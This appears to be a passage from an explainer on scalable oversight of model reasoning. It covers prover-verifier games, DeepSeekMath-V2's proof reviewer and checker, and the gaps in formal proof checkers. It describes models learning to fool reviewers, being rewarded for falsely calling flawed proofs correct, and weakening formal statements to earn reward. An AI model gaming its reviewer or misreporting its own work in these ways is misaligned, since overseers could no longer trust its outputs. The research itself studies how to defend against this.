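Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect shown in the table above, by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This doesn't settle the other experiments or show that training on human approval is safe, but the table is no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

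Experiments with a model as the reviewer give clearer evidence that training can teach a model to persuade its reviewer. In one experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a writer model solved school-level word problems and earned a reward only for a smaller reviewer's approval. The reviewer stayed fixed during each round, so it couldn't become more lenient. When the reviewer had been trained with a thousandth of the writer's computing power, the writer could still win more approval while its own accuracy fell below 20%, even after the reviewer had been retrained several times.

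### Training against a deliberate cheat

To address this problem, Kirchner and colleagues deliberately produce such misleading solutions and train the reviewer on them. Their method is a game between the writer, which they call the prover, and the reviewer, which they call the verifier.

1. The reviewer trains to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples are half right and half wrong, and a program labels them using reference answers.
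2. The writer receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write a right solution that the reviewer accepts. In the sneaky role, it should write a wrong solution that the reviewer accepts.
3. If the reviewer scores a solution above the average for its group, the writer's reward is the difference. The difference counts against the writer if the solution doesn't fit the role, such as a wrong one in the helpful role. Any solution with a below-average score earns −1.
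4. The new solutions join the reviewer's training data. Both models then start the next round from their original parameters, so only the data carry over.

The reviewer is meant to accept the helpful writer's correct solutions and reject every wrong one that a similar writer could produce. Kirchner and colleagues tested the reviewers by training new writers solely to fool them. One reviewer was trained with a hundredth of the computing power used to train the writer. After the initial round, no attack on it succeeded within 8,000 steps. Smaller reviewers also became harder to fool, but more slowly.

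The game also made solutions easier for people to judge. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a writer only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and hard to follow, and people who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. People's judgements of the helpful writer's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right, but less often right than those of the writer trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

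The run most relevant to self-review failed. The reviewer was as large as the writer, and it didn't become harder to fool in later rounds. People also found the solutions hard to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky writer can predict the mistakes of a reviewer that resembles it, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused the failure. If they are right, a model that reviews itself would benefit least from this game.

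The method also depends on reference answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school-level problems. A solution counts as right if its final answer matches the reference, so the reviewer learns to accept flawed positives, which reach the right answer by a bad argument. The sneaky writer can't expose this weakness because it earns no reward for such solutions. People found the sneaky writer's later solutions harder to judge, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed.

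### Checking the reviewer's objections

A proof often has no final answer to compare, so the reward has to depend on the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to review proofs written in ordinary language and then a second model to check its reviews.

1. Mathematicians score a sample of proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
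2. The reviewer learns to list the problems in a proof and give a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
3. Mathematicians also grade a sample of the reviews. A second model learns from these grades to judge whether the reviewer's objections are real and whether they justify the score.
4. The reviewer trains again, and its reward is now multiplied by the second model's grade.

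The second model is needed because a reviewer can give a bad proof the right score for a made-up reason, which is a kind of flawed positive. With this check, the average grade of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model assigned those grades. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so the check seems to have improved only the reviewer's reasons.

Shao and colleagues then trained a writer using the reviewer's scores. At first, when they asked it to prove a statement and assess the proof in one response, it tended to call its work correct even if the separate reviewer could easily find a flaw. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

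reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × grade of the self-assessment

The proof score comes from the reviewer. The table shows the reward if the second model gives every self-assessment full marks.

| Proof | Reviewer's score | Writer calls it correct | Writer calls it fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Flawed, and the reviewer notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
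| Flawed, and the reviewer misses it | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw in a proof raises the model's reward if the reviewer would have found the flaw, but lowers it by 0.24 if the reviewer would have missed it. If the reviewer misses a share m of flaws of a given kind, the average reward is m for calling the proof correct and 0.24 + 0.52m for admitting the flaw. Admitting it therefore gives a higher average reward as long as the reviewer catches more than half of such flaws. The model gets more reward for falsely claiming a proof is correct if the proof contains the kind of mistake the reviewer usually misses.

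As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the reviewer needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The reviewer examines each new proof many times, and the second model checks every review that reports a problem. If the second model confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no review finds a real problem, the proof counts as correct. This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training.

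Repeated review helps with flaws that the reviewer sometimes detects. If each review independently has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 64 reviews will find it 99.9% of the time. But if the reviewer never detects the flaw, it will train on the flawed proof as an example of a correct one. The second model can't prevent this because, during labelling, it checks only reviews that report a problem. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't say how often the two differed.

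The best evidence that the reviews are reliable comes from mathematicians, who graded the system's highest-rated proofs for three competitions. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. These results took a lot of computation, because the system began with 64 proofs of each problem, reviewed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

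Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews. On the others, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. It assessed its own work much better than the untrained writer did, which shows that a model can learn to review difficult arguments well. But the competitions had only 24 problems in total, and mathematicians supplied the standards for both the reviewer and its checker. Other results, such as the improvement from revising proofs of shortlisted Olympiad problems, are based on scores from the system's own reviewer.

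### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker removes the need to trust a model's judgement of the steps. The process has three parts:

1. Someone translates the statement into a formal language such as Lean.
2. A model writes a proof in the same language.
3. A program confirms that every step follows from the rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't.

Persuasive writing has no effect on this program, which rejects any proof with a gap, even one that mathematicians would overlook. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, so this rigour need not weaken results.

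However, the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct translation would be "for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N for which p + 2 is also prime." If the translator leaves out "larger than N", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement for every N. The checker would rightly accept this proof, although it doesn't show that there are infinitely many such pairs.

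Small conventions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translated statement can be true or false for reasons that don't apply to the original. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

A training loop could make such mistakes more common if the same model both translated and proved the statements. When the only reward is for an accepted proof, a translation that makes the problem easier earns reward more often than a faithful one. The model would learn to weaken the statements, even if every proof it wrote was valid.

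Setting the formal statements before training removes this incentive, as long as they translate the original problems correctly. A person then only has to check each statement against its original problem, and the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. If a model does this check instead, its blind spots and leniency can again let errors through, although it has far less text to check.
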